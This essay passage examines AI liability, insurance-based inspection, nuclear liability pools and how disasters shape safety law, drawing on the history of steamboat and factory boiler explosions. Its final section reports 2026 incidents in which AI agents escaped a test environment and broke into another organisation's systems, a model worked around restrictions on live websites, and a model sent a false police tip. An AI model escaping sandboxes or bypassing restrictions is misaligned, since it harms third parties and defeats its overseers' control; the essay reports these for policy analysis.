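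American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants to allow them without either. A legislature could make that change, but the constitutional limits on punitive damages would be harder to overcome. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful, and $1 billion is 10,000 times compensation of $100,000. The court has allowed juries to give some weight to harm that could have happened, but in 2007 it ruled that they may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all the people Weil wants punitive damages to account for are outside the case, and most have not been injured.

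Developers might also respond by hiding their near misses. A developer that expected a billion-dollar award would have a strong reason to settle quietly or to describe an accident as a user's mistake. It might train its models to avoid small, visible failures without fixing the underlying fault. Weil's plan would then make incident reports less useful to other developers.

Some dangers also cause no smaller accident that could lead to a lawsuit. A model that helps someone build a weapon might do no harm until the weapon works. The chance of a smaller accident is then close to zero, so no court award would be large enough to deter developers from taking the risk. A government could instead charge developers a tax or fee based on expected harm, before any accident. This would require no victim and would not be subject to the limits on punitive damages, but officials would have to estimate the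 chance of catastrophe themselves.

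## Insurers as inspectors

An insurance premium works much like such a fee, except that a private company estimates the danger and loses money if its estimate is too low. Suppose a factory owner insures a boiler for $4,000, and the boiler has a 1 percent chance of exploding each year. The insurer expects to pay out $40 a year. If a $10 inspection halves the chance of an explosion, the insurer's expected payout falls by $20, which is more than the inspection costs.

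For insurers to work as inspectors, they must be able to estimate the risk well enough to set a price, examine the machine, and refuse to cover an unsafe one. Refusal protects the public only if the owner can't comfortably run the machine without insurance.

American steamboat insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842, so they had no financial reason to prevent explosions. By 1853 they were reportedly relying on the new federal inspectors' certificates. The explosion rate on the western rivers fell by 71 percent after 1852 with government inspectors checking the boats, so regulation can be effective without insurers as inspectors.

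### Private inspection on land

In Britain, private inspectors examined land boilers for nearly half a century before the law required it. William Fairbairn, an engineer who gave evidence at many inquests, proposed a system of inspection in 1851. In January 1855 he and other Manchester businessmen founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. According to Bartrip, 271 of the 635 steam users they invited had joined by then. The Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* describes it as probably Britain's first boiler inspection authority. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. An inspector sent the owner a report, which the owner was free to ignore. Fairbairn also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection."

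The association paid nothing if an inspected boiler burst. Its committee thought insurance would make owners careless. Many owners wanted insurance anyway, and from 1859 new companies sold it together with inspection. The association lost business to them and in 1864 began to guarantee its work. A biography of Fairbairn on Electric Scotland puts the guarantee at £300 a boiler in the 1870s.

These sums were too small to give an insurer much reason to inspect. Bartrip reports that owners often took out a policy for perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection. If one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the expected payout on such a policy was

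£100 ÷ 2,000 = £0.05, or one shilling a year

Owners bought boiler insurance for the inspection, since no insurer would spend 30 shillings on inspection to save one shilling in claims. Some insurers skipped inspections when they had little money at risk. *Steam Boilers*, on Papers Past, records that in 1880 the Manchester association's chief engineer complained of an insured boiler that had burst at Halifax after more than four years without an internal examination. He worked for a competitor, but Bartrip found the same problem.

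The insurers also paid little for the deaths and injuries that explosions caused. For much of the century, British lawyers thought insurance against liability to the public was contrary to public policy. An explosion that killed a dozen neighbours might therefore cost the insurer no more than one that wrecked an empty boiler house.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together from the start. According to HSB, as the company is now known, some of its founders had discussed the idea at a local society called the Polytechnic Club. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916) gives the company's first premiums as 1 to 1.5 percent of the insured amount, depending partly on the pressure. By 1869 the company had 2,500 boilers under its care. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler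 Inspection and Insurance* reported that when one in Providence was slightly damaged, an inspector went there at once and the company paid for the repair.

Fitch estimated that insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. He thought inspection reduced claims, and that an insurer who cut it would probably lose more than he saved. Inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous. The defects included 1,489 overloaded safety valves, so some owners still took old risks even though they paid for inspection.

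German boiler owners organised in a similar way. After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, local owners founded an inspection association, and owners in other cities copied it. Prussia already required official boiler inspections, and in the early 1870s it exempted the associations' members from them. Owners there still had to have their boilers inspected, but they could choose a private inspector. The associations grew into today's TÜV companies, which also test cars and lifts.

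### Whether inspected boilers were safer

Fairbairn reported three accidents and two deaths in the Manchester association's first eight years, among an average of 1,600 boilers. Other British supporters of inspection later claimed a better record. In a House of Commons debate in the late 1870s, recorded in Hansard's *Boiler explosions resolution*, the miners' leader Thomas Burt said that no boiler under the association's inspection had killed anyone in 25 years. Joseph Cowen, another member, said there had been no explosions at all.

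Burt also cited the National Boiler Insurance Company, which had six explosions in nine years among an average of 4,000 boilers. He gave the rate as 1 in 7,080, but those figures work out at 1 in 6,000. James Bryce, president of the Board of Trade, said the rate for all British boilers was about 1 in 2,000 in both 1871 and 1895 (Hansard).

| Boilers | Period | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester association | 1855–63 | 1 per 4,300 boilers |
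| National Boiler Insurance Company | Nine years to the late 1870s | 1 per 6,000 boilers |
| All boilers in Britain | 1871 and 1895 | About 1 per 2,000 boilers |

The national rate includes the inspected boilers. If a fifth of all boilers were inspected and exploded at the National's rate, the rest must have exploded at a rate of about 1 in 1,700. The inspected boilers would then have been about 70 percent less likely to explode than the rest.

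Inspection does not account for all of that difference. A witness told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that the owners who paid for inspection already kept their boilers in good order. The companies also refused to renew cover on some bad boilers. Each refusal improved the record of the insured boilers and worsened the record of the others, even if it prevented no explosion.

Some evidence suggests that inspection itself helped. In five of the National's six explosions, its inspectors had pointed out defects beforehand, and in the only serious one they had strongly urged a repair. They could recognise a dangerous boiler, and a more cooperative owner could have acted on the warning. Alexander Staveley Hill, a member who opposed compulsory inspection, said that the one society with relevant figures claimed to have prevented at most about half of explosions. That is a plausible upper estimate,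 though the society had an interest in giving a high figure.

### Why Britain refused to make inspection compulsory

Recorded boiler explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s. Better records and greater use of steam explain part of the increase, but Bartrip calculates that deaths rose faster than the horsepower of the engines. In 1869 and 1870 Henry Sheridan, the MP for Dudley, introduced bills to put all boilers under government-supervised inspection. The private inspection bodies lobbied against them, and Fairbairn helped replace the second bill with a select committee.

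The committee was hardly neutral. Its chairman, John Hick, sat on the Manchester association's own committee, and at least 11 members came from manufacturing or trade. In 1871 it rejected compulsory inspection, mainly because it thought inspection could prevent too few explosions to justify compulsion and feared that owners would leave safety to the inspectors. It proposed making owners more clearly responsible for explosions, but Parliament did not pass the bills based on its report.

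In the later Commons debate, Staveley Hill argued that inspection might even lead to deaths. He reasoned that cautious inspectors would insist on low pressure, which would make engines waste fuel, and more miners would die digging the extra coal. He put the toll at ten deaths for every million tons. At that rate, a system that saved 24 people a year, about half of those then dying in explosions, would have had to waste more than 2.4 million tons of coal a year to cause more deaths than it prevented. Burt had argued earlier in the debate that inspection did not hold back improvement, since the pressure in ship boilers had risen from 10 pounds or less to 100 or more under inspection.

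Bartrip attributes the refusal mainly to the lack of any powerful group that consistently wanted compulsory inspection. Unions took up the subject only in the mid-1870s and mainly wanted examinations for the men in charge of boilers. Government departments did not want the work. The private inspectors offered an alternative that let ministers leave the problem alone, and Bartrip thinks the Manchester association almost certainly delayed government action.

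Private inspection reached too few boilers, fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 in 1870. Even if it halved the danger in every boiler inspected, it could have prevented only about a tenth of the country's explosions, and fewer if those boilers were already safer than the rest. The National's chairman told the committee that his company could only refuse to renew a policy. He knew of rejected boilers that stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Insured owners often would not stop work long enough for a proper examination.

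The Manchester association gradually changed its mind about government. Its chief engineer, Lavington Fletcher, wrote in a letter printed in the 1877 biography of Fairbairn that owners still used old and dangerous boilers despite all the association's efforts. The association now wanted official inquiries, which Parliament provided in 1882.

### What happened later in the century

Boiler explosions killed about 71 people a year in the 1860s. The average fell to 29.5 in the first 17 years under the 1882 act, according to Hansard's *Second reading*, the record of a debate on a compulsory inspection bill. There were more boilers by then, so deaths per boiler fell even further. Private inspection and stronger steel may both have helped. Bryce's unchanged rate of 1 in 2,000 is weak evidence against an improvement, because he was guessing at the number of boilers and the act counted many steam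 vessels that were not ordinary boilers.

Speakers in the same debate described another problem with private inspection. In June 1895, 11 boilers at Redcar in Yorkshire exploded together and killed 12 men. An insurer had examined the boilers and recommended changes but had not insisted on them. Charles Fenwick, who introduced the bill, blamed the insurer's fear of losing a customer. The policy was for only £500, so the insurer had little to lose from an explosion. Fortescue Flannery, who opposed parts of the bill, agreed that competition between insurers had sometimes reduced safety.

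By then the Manchester association's members also supported compulsory inspection, as long as private bodies did it. Parliament adopted much the same arrangement in the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901, which required a competent person to examine every factory boiler at least once every 14 months. Insurers' engineers did much of this work. The Factories Act of 1961 kept the system. Its *Part II Safety (General Provisions)* required each report to state the highest pressure allowed, and required a senior engineer to countersign any report by an inspection company's employee.

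The owner could still choose a lenient company, but he could no longer legally run the boiler without an examination. By 1913–14, few explosions involved ordinary mill boilers. Only three of the 68 explosions the Board of Trade investigated that year were in Lancashire, Cornish or similar boilers. Many of the others were in ships, steam pipes and bakers' ovens. One boiler, on a fishing boat, failed because of corrosion after its insurer had covered it without anyone inspecting it.

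Of the 68 explosions, 29 were in equipment that some organization inspected. The Board judged that 14 of those 29 were not due to defects in the material. Calculating an explosion rate for inspected boilers would require knowing how many there were.

The British record suggests that private inspectors can do much of the state's work if the law makes owners use them. While inspection was voluntary, most boilers went uninspected, probably including most of the worst ones.

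### What insurers offer AI companies

Most ordinary business policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover the harm it causes. Some insurers have started to exclude such harm. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy.

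Other companies sell AI insurance. Since 2018, Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for AI products that perform worse than their sellers promised. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a similar policy in 2025. Armilla tests a product, such as a customer-service chatbot, before insuring it, and the policy can pay if the product later gets much worse.

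The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The standard draws on existing guidance, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and requires repeated technical tests. The company hopes businesses will want agents with both a certificate and insurance, much as factory owners wanted Hartford's inspections.

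These insurers mostly examine products that businesses build on frontier models. An insurer can test whether an airline's chatbot promises refunds the airline doesn't offer without learning whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. By early 2026, no insurer had publicly reported inspecting a frontier developer's training methods or unreleased models.

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance against new AI risks, although one source said the amount was much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to pay legal claims.

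### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Boiler insurers could learn from experience. The National insured 4,000 boilers for nine years, a total of 36,000 boiler-years, and recorded six explosions. Insurers can learn about common AI failures in the same way, because businesses use thousands of chatbots and some make expensive mistakes every month.

A catastrophe is much harder to price. Suppose an insurer has covered five frontier developers for ten years, and none has caused one. As with a clean set of evaluation results, this proves less than it seems to. If each developer had a 1 in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of such a clean record would still be

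0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.08

The true yearly chance might instead be 1 in 100,000. Premiums based on these two estimates would differ by a factor of 5,000. Insurers also lack long records of great earthquakes, but geologists can at least study the faults that cause them.

Fitch recognised a milder version of this problem with boilers. He wrote that nobody could estimate when the worst explosions would happen or how much they would cost. The 1905 explosion in Brockton, he said, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. Until shortly before he wrote, insurers had considered about $5,000 a proper average cover for one boiler. He advised providing the best possible inspection. An AI insurer could do the same without pricing the risk precisely, if it had enough money at risk to make inspection worthwhile.

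### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when losses are independent. An insurer that insures 4,000 boilers, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of exploding each year, expects two explosions a year. If the explosions are independent, it will almost never have more than ten in a year.

Now suppose that 4,000 businesses use the same AI model, and there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that a hidden fault will cost each of them $1 million. The expected number of claims is still two a year, so an insurer might collect premiums of about $2 million plus expenses. In most years it pays nothing, but in a year when the fault appears it owes $4 billion, which is 2,000 years of those premiums. An insurer can protect itself by buying reinsurance from other companies. It can also limit the total it will pay or refuse the business, but either choice leaves losses with someone else.

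When ransomware attacks became more common around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require basic protections, such as a second login step for staff. This private inspection helped to reduce ordinary losses, even though it often relied on questionnaires. But a large state-backed attack could hit thousands of customers at once, and from 2023 Lloyd's required its insurers to exclude some losses from such attacks from stand-alone cyber policies.

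AI insurance could develop the same way. Insurers might make chatbots and agents more reliable but have no stake in whether the underlying model causes a disaster. Their standards would then make many products safer but give little information about catastrophic risk.

### Access and refusal

Unlike government offices that test models by agreement, an insurer can make access a condition of the policy, and a developer that wants cover has to accept. The insurer can also ask for information that the developer would not publish, such as records of near misses, and keep it confidential.

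The Redcar problem would be worse with AI. A boiler insurer with thousands of customers could afford to lose one. If only half a dozen companies develop frontier models, an insurer that offends one may lose a sixth of the market. It would also need expensive specialists for a handful of inspections. Several insurers could share one inspection team, which would make it harder for a developer to find a more lenient insurer.

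Refusing cover does not stop a developer from releasing a model, just as it did not stop owners from running boilers that the National had rejected. A large technology company can pay many claims itself. A refusal would matter more to smaller developers, whose investors or business customers may insist on insurance. But customers will mostly ask for protection against their own losses, and neither they nor the investors bear most of the cost of harm to the public.

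### Making insurance compulsory

A government could require every frontier developer to carry liability insurance. Developers would then need the consent of at least one insurer to release a model. Setting a minimum amount of cover would also reduce the judgment-proof problem, in which a company has little to fear from damages it cannot pay.

However, the insurer's interest in preventing a disaster is limited to what it would have to pay. If the law requires $1 billion of cover from a developer with a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the insurer expects to pay only

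0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

The insurer would not spend more than $1 million a year on inspections to avoid that loss, even though the public would gain from spending far more. If the law required $100 billion of cover and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Some people might welcome a ban, but legislators should choose it openly.

Britain required factory boilers to be examined but left insurance optional. The same approach to AI would guarantee some inspection without waiting for insurers to accept catastrophic risks. It would still need a minimum standard for inspectors and someone to check their work, because developers would otherwise have reason to choose the cheapest inspector.

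### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them, and no insurer would take on the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a limit on liability. Insurers formed pools, in which each took a small share of every policy, but together they could cover only $60 million per reactor. The government promised up to $500 million more.

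Reactor operators have since taken over most of the government's part. Each site now carries $500 million of cover from an insurance pool. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. The law frees the industry from liability above that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to help the remaining victims.

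The second layer gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave them another, because it threatened public support for the whole industry. That year, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. An insurance company owned by the operators considers the institute's assessments when it sets premiums for covering damage to the plants themselves.

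The usual objection to the cap is that it makes operators less careful. Kierans and colleagues point out that limiting liability does not limit the harm an accident can do. If an accident cost $200 billion, the industry would pay at most 8 percent of it, so a precaution that was well worth buying for the whole country might look like a waste of money to the operators.

How much the cap weakens the incentive depends on how much the company could have paid without it. An operator worth $10 billion could never have paid $200 billion, so a $16 billion cap removes less deterrence than it first appears to. Operators also have a strong reason to avoid accidents that destroy their own reactors. Japan had no cap when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, but unlimited liability had not made the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, careful enough. The government later put the damage at more than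 20 trillion yen. The company could not pay all of it, and the government had to keep the company solvent.

The effect of a single liability cap on an AI company would depend on the company's value. A $16 billion cap would change little for a start-up worth $5 billion, but it would save a developer worth $500 billion from up to $484 billion of potential damages. The companies with the most to lose, and so the strongest reason to be careful, would get the largest benefit. A cap set as a share of each company's value would avoid this, but it would be harder to enforce because an AI company's value can fall quickly after an accident.

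Kierans and colleagues see a use for liability caps as a reward for developers that a federal body certifies as meeting demanding safety standards. This could bring in companies that would otherwise refuse inspection. But the public would give up some deterrence and compensation in exchange, so the certificate would have to be hard to get. A government could also require inspection without offering a cap.

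A pool might be useful even without a cap. If six developers each promised $5 billion towards any one company's disaster, there would be $30 billion for victims, and each developer would have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. They would be reluctant to share trade secrets with one another, but a shared inspection body could examine each company in confidence. But six companies would spread the risk much less widely than the owners of more than 90 reactors do, and one fault in a widely used training method could affect several of them at once.

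The nuclear insurance pools were always meant to work alongside government regulators. A reactor cannot run without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant and can order a reactor to shut down.

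## What disasters do to legislation

American nuclear operators founded their inspection institute the same year as the Three Mile Island accident. Congress passed both of its early steamboat laws in years when boiler explosions killed unusually many people. Cases like these suggest that governments regulate a dangerous machine only after it has killed enough people to frighten voters.

In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. A boiler explosion that killed a hundred people in front of a crowd would qualify, but ordinary explosions were too common, with more than one a month on the western rivers between 1848 and 1852.

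People who credit disasters with safety laws may be making any of three claims:

- *Disasters cause laws*: without the disaster, the law would have come later or not at all.
- *Disasters cause good laws*: the law that follows makes people safer.
- *Good laws need disasters*: no government passes an effective law until many people have died.

### Six cases

| Disaster | Deaths | Response | Delay |
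|---|---|---|---|
| *Aetna*, New York Harbor, May 1824 | 13 | A House bill, which failed | Weeks |
| *Helen McGregor*, Memphis, February 1830 | About 60 | Federal money for the Franklin Institute's experiments | Eight months |
| *Moselle*, Cincinnati, April 1838 | Between 81 and about 180 | Act of 1838 | 73 days |
| *Redstone*, *Glencoe* and *Saluda*, western rivers, April 1852 | About 200 | Act of 1852 | Five months |
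| *Sultana*, near Memphis, April 1865 | At least 1,100 | Act of 1871 | Nearly six years |
| Grover shoe factory, Brockton, March 1905 | 58 | Massachusetts boiler rules | Two years |

The death tolls are rough. For the *Moselle*, White gives 81 and Langlois and colleagues give 151, while *Invention & Technology* estimates that more than 300 passengers were aboard and that 117 survived. But no plausible correction would make the speed of the response match the number of deaths. The *Sultana* explosion killed at least six times as many people as the *Moselle* explosion and had the slowest response in the table. The *Aetna* explosion killed the fewest and led to a bill within weeks.

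It is easy to give a disaster too much credit for a law that follows it. There were 69 explosions on the western rivers in the five years from 1848 to 1852, or 3.45 in an average three months. If they came at random, the chance of at least one in the three months before any given date was

1 − e<sup>−3.45</sup> ≈ 0.97

Explosions were so frequent that a law Congress passed on a random date would almost certainly have come soon after one. To show that a disaster caused a law, one has to find out what legislators were doing before the disaster.

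Disasters had little effect on legislation in 1824. After the *Aetna* blew up, members of the House proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers. A committee reported a bill, but it died because the session was nearly over and Congress knew almost nothing about steam engines. Six years later, after the *Helen McGregor* exploded while leaving Memphis, the House asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid for the Franklin Institute's experiments. The investigation was a sensible response to a problem that nobody yet understood, though the steamboat bill of 1832 failed.

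The explosion of the *Moselle* is the best evidence that a disaster can cause a law. The *Moselle* was the fastest boat on the western rivers, and according to White, its captain wanted to protect that reputation. On 25 April 1838 it stopped at a raft just above Cincinnati to pick up immigrants. One man had already left the boat because he thought the crew was careless about safety. As the boat pulled away from the raft, all four boilers burst at once, and pieces of it landed in Kentucky, a quarter of a mile across the river. The mayor held a meeting the next day and called on Congress to intervene.

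The Senate had passed a steamboat bill in January, at President Martin Van Buren's urging, but the House refused to act on it until after the *Moselle* exploded. The explosion of the *Pulaski* off North Carolina that June, which killed about a hundred people, may also have influenced the House.

Neither explosion explains why the law was weak. Brockmann dates the first version of the bill to December 1837, four months before the *Moselle* blew up. Congress had received the Franklin Institute's much stronger draft in 1836, and the House could have used it. Instead, the disaster helped pass the bill that was already furthest along.

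### The *Henry Clay* and the Act of 1852

On 28 July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing another boat. About 80 people died, including a former mayor of New York and Andrew Jackson Downing, the country's best-known landscape designer. Congress passed the Act of 1852 within five weeks, but the bill was older than the fire, and the boat's boilers had not exploded.

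| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1848 | A House committee reports a bill to supplement the Act of 1838. |
| 1850 | Congress starts to redraft the steamboat law. |
| 3–9 April 1852 | The *Redstone*, *Glencoe* and *Saluda* explode. |
| 1 May 1852 | A steamboat captain writes to Senator John Davis about his bill. |
| 5 July 1852 | The *St. James* explodes on Lake Pontchartrain. |
| 28 July 1852 | The *Henry Clay* burns. |
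| 20 August 1852 | The *Atlantic* sinks on Lake Erie after a collision, with at least 150 deaths. |
| 25 August 1852 | The House passes the bill. |
| 30 August 1852 | The bill becomes law. |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 254* of 1848 was a modest attempt to repair the old system. The redrafting that began in 1850 went much further, and Bernhardt describes how engineers' associations sent petitions and delegates to Washington to influence it. In *Memorial of Benjamin Crawford, in behalf of the Pittsburg association of engineers*, Crawford asked Congress in 1852 to pass Senate bill 223. Captain Thomas Haldeman wrote to Davis, complaining that the 1838 law had been a constant tax without any benefit.

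Haldeman saw an explosion himself in December 1850. He was about to leave a wharf in New Orleans when two of the *Knoxville*'s four boilers burst nearby, throwing the boat's iron safe over two other steamboats and into a third. He wrote that he could never forget the cries of scalded people struggling in the river. He wanted a law requiring every steamboat to carry Cadwallader Evans's safety guard, the alarm that engineers came to hate. Seeing the disaster made him want a law, but it did not help him judge which device would work.

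The explosions of early 1852 gave the bill's supporters plenty of evidence. A writer in Scientific American later recalled that explosions on the *Redstone*, *Glencoe* and *Saluda* had killed more than 200 people in one week. The *Glencoe* had just tied up at St. Louis when three of its boilers burst. A piece of iron went through the roof of a house and killed a woman in her chair. US Deadly Events' *1852 — April 3, Sidewheel steamer Glencoe Boiler Explosion/Fire, St. Louis, MO* gives estimates of 40 to 62 deaths, though one older account says more than 80. In July, the explosion on the *St. James* killed about 40 more people, according to US Deadly Events' *1852 — July 5, Steamboat St. James Boiler Explosion/Fire, Lake Pontchartrain, LA*.

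Some published death tolls are too high. The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* says that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act. In Denault's series, explosions on the western rivers killed 150 people in 1851 and 238 in all of 1852. The article's total may include fires and collisions. White repeats a newspaper's figure of 600 deaths from explosions on the Mississippi in 1849, but Denault's series has 126 for all the western rivers that year. Members of Congress did not have Denault's series, though, and may have believed the newspapers.

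The House passed the bill by 147 votes to 27, according to Voteview's *32nd Congress > House > Vote 303*. It would still have passed if 59 of its supporters had voted against it. One fire on the Hudson is unlikely to have changed that many minds in four weeks.

The fire could still have affected the timing. The bill became law on 30 August, the day before the session ended. A bill that most members support can die because they never get around to voting on it, as the *Aetna* bill did. The *Henry Clay* and the *Atlantic* gave the House a strong reason to vote before going home. Without them, the bill might have waited a few months, until the next session began in December.

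White argues that fear of sudden, random death was the only reason for steamboat regulation, and that Americans had not changed their minds about regulation in general. Fear probably explains why Congress dealt with steamboats before other dangerous industries, but people were frightened in both 1838 and 1852, so it does not explain why the 1852 law was so much better than the 1838 one. The main difference was that engineers and legislators had spent years finding out what was wrong with the first law.

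### Why similar disasters had different results

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together. A disaster mainly supplies the recognised problem, so the result depends on the proposal and the politics. In 1824 Congress had no good proposal. In 1838 it had two, and the House took up the weaker one. By 1852 it had a detailed bill with organised supporters.

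The steamboat industry was also more divided in 1852 than the size of the vote suggests. Langlois and colleagues report that eastern owners tended to oppose the bill, while western owners wanted the government to take over the inspections they had been paying for. Many owners also wanted the government to license engineers. An owner who hired only well-trained engineers had higher costs than a rival who hired anyone, and a licensing rule would bind them both. The engineers themselves hoped that licences would drive out untrained men who worked for low wages. Most opponents in Congress were Democrats, but the bill had support from both parties. After it became law, a supporter complained in Scientific American that people were making it political.

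The location of a disaster also mattered. The Senate Committee on Commerce counted 272 steamboat accidents, 207 of them on the western rivers. Yet the first explosion to produce a federal bill happened in New York Harbor, where newspapers publicized it widely. The next year an explosion on the *Teche* reportedly killed 60 people on the Mississippi, and no federal law followed. That figure may be too high, since Denault gives only 30 deaths on the western rivers for the whole of 1825. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought people responded more to disasters close to home than to total losses.

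The *Sultana* shows that a disaster can kill a huge number of people and still do little to change the law in the wrong circumstances. On 27 April 1865 the steamboat was carrying about 2,000 Union soldiers home from Confederate prison camps, although its certificate allowed fewer than 400 people. One of its four boilers had leaked on the way, and the captain had accepted a hasty patch because he might have lost the contract to carry the soldiers if he had waited for a proper repair. The boat exploded a few hours after leaving Memphis. Newspapers were still full of President Lincoln's murder, and soldiers had caught and killed his assassin the day before. After four years of war, the deaths of more soldiers may also have seemed less shocking than the deaths of families on a passenger boat.

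The 1852 law probably reduced the pressure for a new one. White thinks the *Sultana* disaster would probably not have happened if the captain and the army had obeyed the law, so the obvious remedy was to enforce it. Congress passed a short amending act in 1866, which dealt partly with inspectors' salaries, but did not replace the law until 1871. The *Sultana* had an unusual type of boiler with many narrow tubes, which clogged easily in muddy water. After two more boats with such boilers exploded, owners stopped using the design on the lower Mississippi, though no statute required it.

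Massachusetts responded to the Brockton explosion more carefully than Congress had to the *Moselle*. The factory's boiler shot up through the building, which collapsed and burned with workers inside. A boiler at another shoe factory, in Lynn, exploded the following year. By then insurers had been inspecting American boilers for about forty years, so legislators could get advice from people who had seen thousands of them. In 1907 the legislature created a board of experts to write the rules, so it did not have to settle every technical question itself while voters were demanding action.

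Disasters therefore caused, or at least hastened, some laws, but not reliably good ones. Governments can also pass good laws without a disaster at home. France regulated its boilers in 1823 because of explosions abroad. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI without a mass-casualty accident, although it is too early to know how well those laws work.

### The AI incidents of 2026

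The deadliest event of 2026 with a possible link to a frontier model was a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children. It happened during the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November that officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The American military was using the software company Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

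Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Until it does, legislators cannot know whether a rule about AI would have saved the children.

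Other incidents did less harm but had clearer causes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating exploited several security flaws in turn to escape their test environment, then broke into another organisation's live systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report, published on 26 August.

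OpenAI paused some of its training twice that summer and autumn. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Axios covered the announcement in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. The second pause was broader. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

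*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes OpenAI made. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for ways out of the test environment so that staff can close those routes. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

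On 9 October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

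In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

OpenAI itself decided when to pause and resume, and Anthropic decided what to suspend. Congress passed no law in response to any of these incidents. The incidents fit only part of Birkland's definition. They revealed a possibility of greater harm, since a model that can break into one company's systems might break into a hospital's. But they had no obvious group of victims, and the companies usually learned about them well before the public did. When the *Moselle* exploded, the public knew immediately, and thousands of people rushed to the river to help.

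### Public demand without a disaster

Worry about AI grew sharply before any of these incidents. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT shortly before the first survey, and by the second, millions of people had tried it and seen what a language model could do.

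In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys, including a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

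These polls do not measure how much people would give up for regulation. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still vote based on the price of groceries. The November 2026 congressional elections are a better test because candidates had to decide which issues would win votes.

Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on. They talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

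Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis published after the vote, found little sign that AI decided elections outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured AI safety did well. According to the analysis, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

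Demand for AI regulation has grown without a mass-casualty accident that investigators have clearly traced to a frontier model, mostly over harms that people can already see. Congress could respond to that demand with laws on electricity prices and children's chatbots and never give an inspector access to an unreleased model. Similarly, a steamboat law that dealt only with racing would have pleased many frightened passengers but left the boilers uninspected.

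### When near misses come to seem normal

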